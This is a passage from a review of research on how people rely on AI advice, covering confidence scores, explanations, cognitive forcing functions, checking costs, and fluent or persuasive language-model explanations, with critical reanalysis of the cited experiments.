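| Wrong advice accepted (*F*) | 50% | 62% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Response bias (*c*) | −0.42 | −0.74 |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 75% of the time | 72.5% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 65% | 63% |

Her ability to tell right advice from wrong barely changes, but she becomes much readier to accept advice. If *p* is the share of cases the model gets right, her accuracy changes by 0.08 × *p* − 0.12 × (1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.6. The same explanations would therefore look helpful or harmful depending on the model's accuracy.

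A strong readiness to accept advice can be reasonable when the model is usually right. With a *d′* of 0.84 and a model that is right 75% of the time, the officer would reach her highest possible accuracy, 76.5%, by accepting 96% of the right advice and 81% of the wrong advice. If the model were right only half the time, she would do best with no bias toward accepting or rejecting its advice.

However, *d′* also depends on how good the person is at the task itself. Suppose an officer never looks at the model's predictions and is right about 70% of applicants, both when the model is right and when it is wrong. Her answers will match 70% of its right predictions and 30% of its wrong ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.05. She appears to distinguish well between right and wrong advice, even though she hasn't read any of it.

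If people answer before seeing the advice, researchers can measure their response to it more directly by using only the cases where the advice disagrees with their first answer. Relative AI reliance is then the hit rate, and 1 minus relative self-reliance is the false-alarm rate. For the officer with 200 applications, *d′* falls slightly, from 0.97 to 0.87, while *c* moves from 0.48 to −0.09, which means she used to favour her own answers and now slightly favours the model's. Even this *d′* may not reflect scrutiny of the model, because she may know which of her own answers were likely to be wrong.

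The formulas also assume that a person's sense of how good the advice is follows two normal curves of equal spread, one for right advice and one for wrong. If that is only roughly true, small differences in *d′* mean little.

### Confidence scores

An AI can also show people how likely it is to be right. An early experiment in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* compared these confidence scores with explanations. Seventy-two people predicted whether strangers earned more than $50,000, using eight facts such as occupation and years of education. For each of 40 cases, they gave their own answer and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of the participants also saw a confidence score giving the number of times out of 10 that the AI was right about similar people. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence and checked that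 the scores matched the AI's actual success rate.

As intended, people who saw the AI's confidence scores chose its answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and somewhat less often when it was below 60%. Without the scores, people relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. The pattern was similar among participants who decided whether to delegate a case to the AI without seeing its answer.

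But better calibrated reliance did not make people significantly more accurate. On their own, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI, and they were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. When the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so there was little to gain from switching. When it was unsure, the case was usually hard for people too, and their own answer was no better. The researchers conclude that calibration improves accuracy only if people know something the AI doesn't. They had tried to give people this advantage by hiding marital status, the most useful fact, from the AI in half the groups, but this made no significant difference to how much people relied on the AI.

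To test explanations, the researchers recruited nine more people and showed them bars indicating how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers hoped that an uncertain prediction would look uncertain because no fact would stand out. These participants relied on the AI about equally at all levels of its confidence, as did people given no extra information. They could have found the same warning in the bars as in the score, but only by adding up the bars' lengths. However, with nine people per group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

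Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied what happens when an AI's confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered first, then saw advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time and expressed high, moderate or low confidence. In eight puzzles, the AI's confidence was helpful, high when it was right and low when it was wrong. In seven, its confidence was misleading, high when it was wrong and low when it was right. In the other five, its confidence was moderate.

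Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. Fregosi and colleagues report the behaviour that produced these gains as odds, which convert to the following percentages.

| Situation | AI highly confident | AI slightly confident |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right: still wrong at the end | 35% | 86% |
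| First answer right, advice wrong: wrong at the end | 32% | 12% |

People clearly respond to expressed confidence, and they fail to use most of the right answers that an AI gives hesitantly. But everyone in the experiment used the same AI, whose confidence label (high or low) matched whether its answer was right about half the time. Fregosi and colleagues then sorted its answers into "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" ones, so the experiment does not compare a well-calibrated AI with a badly calibrated one, although those terms suggest it does. A single answer can hardly be miscalibrated, since an AI that is 60% confident should be wrong four times out of ten. The two sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone solved in the same order, so some of the 18-point gap may come from differences in difficulty.

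Participants rated the advice as slightly more useful when the label was helpful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatch between confidence and correctness. Alternatively, people may sometimes have recognised a right answer and found it more useful when the AI had been sure of it.

### Seeing how the AI reached its answer

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested explanations of AI advice based on more than one kind of information. They showed 240 people in Germany and Austria 16 advertisements for used cars, with photographs and technical details, and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. Participants saw the AI's advice straight away. The AI, GPT-5.1, assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both together.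 All participants saw the combined verdict. A two-by-two design varied whether they also saw the two separate verdicts and whether they saw explanations in prose.

Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not help people catch the AI's errors. Participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy still rose by about three percentage points, because the AI was right 75% of the time and people followed more of its correct advice.

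The published rates are enough to calculate *d′* and *c*, at least for participants as a whole.

| | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| With explanations | 0.35 | −0.49 |
| Without separate verdicts | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| With separate verdicts | 0.30 | −0.51 |

The separate verdicts changed almost only response bias, meaning how readily people accepted advice whether it was right or wrong. With explanations, discrimination (the ability to tell right advice from wrong) also rose slightly, but Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects on right and wrong advice, so the rise could be due to chance. People discriminated poorly in every condition. Even those who saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations were right only 66.9% of the time, and would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice. When participants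 overrode the AI, its advice was more than twice as likely to be right as wrong.

When the separate verdicts agreed, displaying them raised the acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered the overriding of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Displaying conflicting verdicts changed neither rate. Yet the researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was right equally often in both situations, so agreement did not indicate that the advice was right. People apparently treated two verdicts from the same model as independent confirmation. In an ordinary system, unlike in this experiment, a conflict between verdicts may well predict errors, and people who receive feedback might learn to use it.

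### Trust, responsibility and harmful switches

Explanations could increase acceptance in several ways, and *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) looked for two of them. In the study, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars cost more or less than $15,000, before and after seeing an AI's answer. About half also saw a feature-based explanation. The model was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it got half the cases wrong. They counted how often each person switched from a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome.

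Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and the analysis suggests that this had two opposing effects on harmful switches. Greater perceived transparency was associated with fewer harmful switches when the other ratings were held constant (−0.26 in standardised units). But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and more responsibility assigned to the AI, and both of these were associated with more harmful switches. The paths through trust and responsibility totalled 0.43, so the net association between perceived transparency and harmful switches was 0.17. Neither trust nor responsibility had a significant effect on helpful switches.

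A reduced sense of responsibility is another possible mechanism, because an officer who feels that the decision is partly the model's may see less reason to examine it. But the evidence for these mechanisms is weak. The correlation between explanations and harmful switches was only 0.11, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. The remaining evidence is a mediation analysis that uses ratings from after the task, so the switches may have influenced the ratings. The outcome is also a count of harmful switches, so someone who began with more right answers had more opportunities to abandon one. Relative self-reliance corrects for this by dividing by the number of opportunities.

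### Moving part of the way

Lee and See pointed out that reliance is often a matter of degree, and *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) measured it that way. In the study, 218 people read the CVs of six job applicants and rated from 0 to 100% how well each one suited a position in insurance and finance. They could see an algorithm's rating on the screen, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had affected the algorithm's rating.

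The charts were meant to expose the errors. For the underrated applicants, the bars were also too low, so they contradicted the CV. For example, one chart showed an applicant's final grade counting strongly against him, although the grade was above average.

On average, participants' ratings differed from the algorithm's by 15 points when it was accurate and by 27 points when it was not, so people did notice the inaccuracy. They also reported that the inaccurate ratings were further from what they had expected. But people who saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate ratings than people who didn't. For accurate ratings, explanations made no significant difference. Explanations also didn't change how much people said they trusted the algorithm, so the effect would not have shown up in a questionnaire alone.

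Hunsicker and colleagues predicted that explanations would make errors more surprising, but the explanations did not have this effect. The effect on people's ratings came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs replication. Its cause is also uncertain. People may have taken the existence of a chart as a sign of quality, or believed what it showed about the applicant's grades. Testing an empty explanation would help distinguish these possibilities.

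The measure is also limited because nobody gave a rating before seeing the algorithm's, so the researchers could not calculate a weight of advice or tell how far any one person moved. A participant who ended up 15 points from the algorithm's rating may have moved 20 points towards it, or may have held that view from the start. The comparison between groups is still fair because participants were randomly assigned.

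### What counts as appropriate reliance

Researchers agree that people should rely on AI appropriately, but disagree about what that means. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of classifying the same behaviour. Ten of their 22 experiments used what they call the traditional view, ten used relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and two used one that focuses on how far the technology dominates the person.

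| First answer → advice → final answer | Traditional view | Relative reliance | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → wrong → wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong → right → right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right → wrong → right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right → wrong → wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |

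Depending on the definition, a person who corrects a mistake by accepting right advice is either relying appropriately or overrelying in a beneficial way. Mishra and colleagues count every correct final decision as appropriate reliance, which makes it the same as accuracy. When a person and the AI give the same right answer, Fregosi and colleagues count keeping it as appropriate reliance only if the person's confidence rises, so someone who was already completely confident cannot qualify.

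All these definitions judge a decision by its outcome, but a sensible decision can turn out badly. The officer in the earlier example is right 70% of the time, and her model is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the model is right in about 79 of every 100 disagreements. Unless the file or the explanation helps her identify which 79, she should follow the model every time. Her relative AI reliance will then be 100% and her relative self-reliance 0%, and researchers will record 21 cases of overreliance. A colleague who tosses a coin in each disagreement will score about 50% on both measures. Both officers have the same average score, although the first makes 79 correct decisions and the second only about 50.

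*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* instead compares people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. People can lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by failing to tell good advice from bad, and the framework separates these two kinds of loss. By this standard, the first officer relies on the model as she should. To reduce errors, the bank has to give her better information, and telling her to be more sceptical would make things worse. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explanations, also argues that judging whether reliance is appropriate requires considering how accurate the person and the AI each are.

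Outcome measures are simpler because they require only the right answers. To calculate the rational benchmark, researchers must also decide what a participant could have known and how bad each kind of mistake is. These choices can change whether a decision counts as appropriate reliance. Suppose the model predicts that an applicant will repay, the officer disagrees, and she correctly puts the chance that the model is right at 79%. If turning away a good borrower costs the bank 1 unit and a default costs it 5, granting the loan has an expected cost of 0.21 × 5 = 1.05, compared with 0.79 for refusing it. She should refuse even though the model is probably right, but an outcome measure would count most such refusals as underreliance.

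*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that advice on personal and moral questions has no right answer to score it against. The paper instead studies how people choose between AI advisers whose recommendations and values match their own to different degrees.

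## Mental effort: when people check an explanation

An explanation can expose a model's mistake only if someone checks it. If the shopkeeper's two missed payments were the bank's clerical error, the loan officer could discover this by opening the payment records, but she will miss it if she just glances at the list of reasons and accepts the prediction. Researchers have two main accounts of why people so often skip this check.

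### Two accounts of overreliance

Dual-process theories distinguish fast, automatic judgement by rules of thumb (System 1) from slow, effortful analysis (System 2). In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) apply this distinction to AI advice. They argue that people settle on a general rule, such as "the model is usually right", and rarely analyse each recommendation and its explanation. People may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. If so, the officer won't think an application through unless something prompts her to.

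Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a strategic choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. People weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they would gain by it. They make the argument in words, but one way to write it is that the officer checks a prediction if

*w* × *f* × *V* > *C*

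Here *w* is her estimate of the chance that the model is wrong about this applicant, and *f* is the chance that checking would reveal the error. *V* is what correcting an error is worth to her, and *C* is the effort checking takes. Both are in minutes of her time in this example.

| Situation | *w* | *f* | *V* | Expected gain | *C* | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20% | 75% | 40 | 6 | 10 | No |
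| The explanation links to the payment records | 20% | 75% | 40 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| No explanation, but errors matter twice as much to her | 20% | 75% | 80 | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| The explanation links to the records and also raises her trust | 5% | 75% | 40 | 1.5 | 3 | No |

In the last row, the explanation makes checking easier but also makes it seem unnecessary, so she still accepts the prediction. If a list of reasons took as long to check as the whole file, the first row would still apply to her.

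The accounts overlap, because accepting the model's answer without thinking may be a habit that the officer formed when checking rarely helped. They differ more clearly in what they imply for the bank, which should interrupt her on the dual-process account, but make checking easier or give her more to gain from it on the cost-benefit account.

### Forcing people to think

Buçinca and colleagues tested three kinds of interruption, which they call cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs make doctors pause before they settle on a diagnosis.

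The analysis covered 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the simple designs, people saw its suggestion straight away, with an explanation showing how much carbohydrate each of four replacements would save and how similar it would taste. In the forcing designs, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or give their own answer first.

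| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs clearly reduced overreliance on this choice, but in cases the AI got wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. On the complete answer, which also required the right replacement, agreement with wrong suggestions fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

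Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong for a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Based on these rough figures, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI was right more than about 80% of the time.

People also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least. If a bank let its officers choose their own interface, they might therefore choose one with which they catch few of the AI's errors.

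Later tests of forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In Spillner and colleagues' study of student drop-out, answering first even increased overreliance.

The content of the prompt seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. Before reviewing the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some answered "what if" questions about changing a key step, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Combining the two kinds of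 question may have been ineffective or even harmful. If any interruption were enough to start careful thought, the combination should have worked at least as well as either kind alone. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful than the questions about assumptions.

### Explanations as questions

Danry and colleagues (2023) framed explanations as questions. The screen could ask the officer whether payments missed through the bank's own error are evidence that the shopkeeper will default, instead of stating that missed payments raised his risk. She would then have to draw the conclusion herself, and might notice that it doesn't follow. On the cost-benefit account, however, a question helps only if it directs her to something she can check, because answering it also takes effort.

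In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with one of six kinds of support, which included AI-generated questions about its suggestion. Accuracy rose significantly among people who saw how confident the AI was, but not among those who received the AI's questions or entered their own feedback.

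This is weak evidence against questions. Only 18 people used each kind of support, and a significant improvement in one small group but not in another doesn't show that the two groups differed. The paper is also inconsistent about which ordinary explanations improved accuracy, since the abstract lists textual ones and the results list visual ones. The questions also encouraged people to reflect on a suggestion they had already seen, which is not quite the same as replacing the explanation with a question.

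### People who enjoy thinking

If people overrely on AI because they avoid mental effort, those who enjoy mental effort should overrely less. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems."

Buçinca and colleagues split their participants in half by need for cognition. In the high half, forcing reduced agreement with the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%, a statistically significant drop. In the low half, agreement fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly benefits people who already enjoy thinking, and could therefore widen the gap between the two groups.

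The evidence for a wider gap is weaker than this suggests. The paper tests the effect of forcing in each half separately, and drops of 20 and 13 points could easily differ by chance in samples of this size. On the meals the AI got wrong, the share of people who chose the right ingredient rose almost as much in the low half (from 9% to 26%) as in the high half (from 8% to 29%). The difference was clearer for the complete answer, where the high half improved from 2% to 11% and the low half from 3% to 6%.

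Without forcing, people who enjoy thinking followed more wrong suggestions than others did. This was partly because the others made more mistakes of their own, and picking a different wrong ingredient does not count as overreliance.

Later studies have not found a consistent effect of need for cognition. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight loan applications. Some worked without AI, some saw only its advice, and the rest also saw one of four types of explanation. People with high and low need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or in mental effort. Both groups said the explanation mattered less to them than the facts about the applicant but more than the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

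The explanations in this study appeared automatically. Cau and Spano had noted that differences in earlier research mostly emerged when people had to request an explanation or answer first, so the trait may matter only when using the interface takes extra work. However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the groups were equal, and splitting people into halves makes real differences harder to detect.

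*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025), by the same researchers, reanalysed part of these data together with data from a study of job applications. When the AI was wrong and expressed low confidence, feature-based explanations of the individual case were associated with less overreliance than summaries of the model's rules or general logic, but only among people with low need for cognition. Among people with high need for cognition, they were associated with more. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking used the details to construct a justification for the AI's answer. But the result comes from only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = .041), so it gives a bank little reason to match explanations to its officers' personalities.

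### When checking is cheap

The best evidence for the cost-benefit account comes from five maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants. Participants had to say which of four exits connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its proposed route, which went through a wall when its answer was wrong.

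Without the highlighted route, people accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). Showing the route reduced overreliance in hard mazes (50 by 50), but not detectably in easy or medium ones. This roughly fits the cost-benefit account, because checking the route takes only a little less effort than solving an easy maze, but much less than solving a hard one. However, the researchers had also expected the route to help in medium mazes.

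The researchers then varied how hard the explanation was to use. One group received the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right..."), which contained the same information but took more effort to follow. In medium and hard mazes, this group accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. Another version made errors obvious by turning the route blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

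In an experiment with hard mazes, 114 people also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct solution earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more effort. The 76 participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward for a highlighted route or written directions. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

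These participants checked the explanations without needing an interruption to prompt them, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the dual-process account. The preregistered test also found no effect of need for cognition on how much the explanations helped. But a route through a maze is an unusual explanation. It reduces the effort of checking (lowering *C* in the inequality) and makes the check nearly conclusive (raising *f*), since the route either crosses a wall or doesn't.

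*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, and that showing how the AI reached the answer is usually not enough. In the paper's example, an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. If it answers "Ulm" and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted source, the reader can confirm the answer at once. By contrast, if an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise at the beginning, the reader still has to read to the end to find out that the critic hated the film.

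Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them, explanations let people verify the answer, and in all five the human and AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the remaining 24, the combination did not outperform both. In the other three it appeared to, but showing people the AI's predictions and confidence without explanations had worked just as well. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and the mazes are one of the five successes. The tasks also differed in many other ways.

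Fok and Weld suggest a sharper test of an explanation, which is whether people can use it to verify the AI's answer. Suppose people must find the nearest of three exits from a maze. Highlighting only the route to the AI's choice would not help much, because people would still have to work out the distances to the other two exits. Highlighting the routes to all three would let them compare the lengths.

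The argument suggests that explanations may not help the loan officer much. She can check in the file that the shopkeeper missed two payments, but not whether he will default. A prediction can be wrong despite a sound reason or right despite a bad one, so if she spots a bad reason, she still has to assess the application from scratch. Explanations may help her catch errors of fact, such as the clerical error, but these may be only a small share of the model's mistakes.

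Later work on chatbots supports the distinction between explaining an answer and making it easier to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a preregistered experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Overreliance was lower when answers included links to sources or when wrong explanations contained visible inconsistencies.

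In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some still accepted a chatbot's answers without verifying them. Others asked the chatbot to check its own answer, which takes little effort but is unlikely to reveal an error.

### Explanations people would rather not see

Checking an explanation takes effort, and it can also lead people to make less profitable decisions. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers for a private American lender, with real loans of $10,000 at stake. An AI predicted each borrower's risk of default. When explanations showed that it had penalised borrowers for being women or not being White, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it was more profitable.

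*Explanations on Mute*, by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Participants who earned a bonus if the loans were repaid were keener than the others to see the predictions but more likely to avoid the explanations. When the experiment drew attention to possible discrimination, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants without the bonus.

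This gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender, so a general dislike of reading explanations cannot account for it. The preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), mentions odd and even telephone numbers. Chan interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance, which lets people follow a discriminatory recommendation and collect the bonus with a clearer conscience.

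This fits the inequality if *C* includes the discomfort of knowing. But the result complicates the advice to raise the stakes. In the mazes, paying people for correct answers gave them a reason to look for errors. A bonus for repaid loans gives a loan officer a reason to use the model's predictions and a reason not to ask how it made them. The bank would need to also reward her for finding unfair reasons behind the predictions, or show her the explanation whether or not she asks for it.

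In a second experiment, which involved no conflict with fairness, people misjudged how useful an explanation would be. They evaluated a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

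This information should have made the explanation more valuable. Participants now knew to discount the label if the gap was the reason for it, and if it wasn't, the warning still applied. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for it fell by 25.6%. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when the experimenters guided participants through the reasoning, although participants may also have taken this guidance as a sign that a higher offer was the right answer.

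The finding limits what we can conclude from the cost-benefit account. People may respond to the effort and benefit they perceive and still skip a check that would have been well worth doing. A loan officer who knows about the clerical error might think she no longer needs the model's reasons, even though those reasons would show her whether the error had affected its prediction.

### Data that would separate the accounts

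Many existing results fit both accounts. A 30-second wait may prompt analysis, as Buçinca and colleagues intended, but Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing functions work by making it harder to rely on the AI. To separate the two accounts, the bank would have to vary the prompt to analyze and the effort of checking independently.

It could again place the accounts either nearby or several screens away, this time choosing at random for each application. It could also randomly display a short question, such as "What might the model have missed?", which the officer can ignore with almost no effort. The table gives invented figures for how often she might open the accounts under three hypotheses.

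| Hypothesis | Far away, no prompt | Far away, prompt | Nearby, no prompt | Nearby, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only cost and gain matter | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Only a prompt starts analysis | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| She needs both a prompt and an easy check | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

She may open the accounts without reading them, so the bank should plant an error in some of them that a careful reader would catch. The bank should also ask her now and then how likely she thinks the model is to be wrong. The on-screen prompt might raise her estimate, and according to the cost-benefit theory this alone would lead her to check more. If she checks more while her estimate stays the same, the prompt has probably interrupted a habit.

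Another test would vary the reward from one application to the next. An officer who decides whether each check is worth the effort should open the accounts more often when a correct decision earns a large bonus, and less often as soon as the bonus is small. If the bonus only interrupts her routine, she should keep checking for a while after it is gone. Vasconcelos and colleagues changed the bonus only once, halfway through the task, so their experiment was not designed to show how quickly people adjust.

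## Fluent and persuasive explanations from language models

Suppose the bank replaces the loan officer's list of reasons with a paragraph from a language model. She reads that the shopkeeper's debts are heavy for his income, that the two missed payments suggest the strain is beginning to show, and that nine years in business, though encouraging, do not outweigh these warning signs. The paragraph contains the same facts as the list, but it connects them into a story about a struggling business. That story may be false, yet the paragraph reads as though someone had thought the case through.

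A language model that explains why a loan should be refused could have written an equally fluent paragraph in favour of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without being faithful, that is, without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Feature-based explanations can be unfaithful too, but with prose, readers may also treat length, fluency and tone as signs of quality, even when these are unrelated to whether the answer is right.

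### Why convincing prose is a weak clue

When a colleague advises the officer, a convincing argument is some evidence that he is right, because people usually find it harder to argue well for a bad recommendation. How much it should sway her depends on a ratio:

odds that the advice is right = earlier odds × (share of right advice that comes with a convincing argument / share of wrong advice that does)

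Suppose the colleague is right 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1. He argues convincingly for 80% of his right recommendations and 40% of his wrong ones. A convincing argument doubles the odds to 6 to 1, so the officer should put the chance that he is right at 86%. Now suppose a language model is also right 75% of the time but writes convincingly for 98% of its right answers and 96% of its wrong ones. A convincing argument from the model should raise her estimate only slightly, to just over 75%. If she gives it the same weight as her colleague's argument, she will put the chance that the model is right at 86% and trust it too much.

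She can still learn from the paragraph's content, for example if it mentions a debt she overlooked or contradicts the file. An experiment on fluency therefore has to separate an explanation's fluency from its content.

### Length and tone as cues

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested the length and tone of explanations with 301 people. Participants read questions with a language model's explanations of its answers, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, but did not show it to participants.

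With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, was about 0.6 for people's estimates and between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' own confidence. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that the explanations did not convey to readers. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

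In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the explanations. Each began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words.

People were more confident when the explanation was worded with more certainty or was longer. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (0.54, compared with 0.57 for the nine-word version). The researchers had fixed the answers before varying the length, so the answers with longer explanations were no better. The longer explanations contained more reasoning, which people could have used to spot mistakes, but there was no sign that people used it that way.

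The researchers assigned the tone without regard to the model's confidence, so it was unrelated to accuracy in these trials. To see how honest wording might affect people's estimates, they selected the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This only simulated honest wording, since every participant also saw mismatched wording. People who saw only matched wording might learn to rely on it more.

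Although matched wording improved participants' estimates, it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants chose a different answer from the model mostly on questions it often got wrong. When they did, the model was right 39% of the time and they were right 33% of the time. As in the earlier experiment with confidence scores, knowing that an answer is doubtful helps people only if they can find a better one.

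The models in this study were much weaker than current ones, so the finding that people overestimate their accuracy may not apply to current models. The effect of length may be more likely to last, since it concerns how people read.

### Neutral and persuasive narratives

Marusich and colleagues tested whether persuasive writing changes decisions. Their 320 participants judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. In each task, one group of 40 saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and three other groups also saw a narrative explanation. GPT-4o's predictions were correct about 67% to 69% of the time for the students and 72% to 76% for the incomes.

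The prompts for the three kinds of narrative differed only in their last instruction. For neutral narratives, the researchers asked GPT-4o to explain its prediction. For mildly persuasive ones, they asked for "a persuasive style", and for extremely persuasive ones, "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". One extreme narrative described a 28-year-old manager "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". The narratives appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read them. Each participant judged 20 cases after six practice cases, rated their confidence, and learned after each decision whether it was right.

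The researchers had preregistered three hypotheses, which means they recorded them before collecting the data. They added the other analyses later.

| Outcome | Preregistered prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Falls as persuasion increases | No significant difference (p = .44) |
| Agreement with the AI | Rises as persuasion increases | Higher with neutral narratives than with predictions alone (p = .03), but no further rise |
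| Match between confidence and accuracy | Best without persuasion | No substantial difference |
| Agreement with right and wrong predictions | None (exploratory) | Much of the rise seemed to come from wrong predictions |
| Time to decide | None (exploratory) | Longest with extreme persuasion |
| Participants who were more accurate than the AI | None (exploratory) | 30% with predictions alone, 31% with neutral narratives, 23% and 24% with persuasive ones; not significant |

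Only the result on agreement supports the idea that prose makes people more compliant, and it did not follow the pattern the researchers had predicted. The difference between mildly persuasive narratives and predictions alone was not quite significant, and agreement seemed to taper off when the persuasion was extreme. Readers may have recognised the propaganda and discounted it. Automatic text analysis confirmed that the three styles differed, but a text can have many features of persuasive language without persuading its readers.

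The narratives could have influenced people without measurably changing their accuracy. If people followed an AI that is right 70% of the time five percentage points more often, regardless of whether it was right, their accuracy would rise by only two points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. Marusich and colleagues interpret the exploratory results as a sign that people became worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but they report no significance test for this pattern, so it needs a replication designed to detect it.

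People who saw a narrative should have decided faster, because timing started only after the whole narrative had appeared and they had already had time to study the case. Instead they were slower, perhaps because they were still making sense of the exaggerated language.

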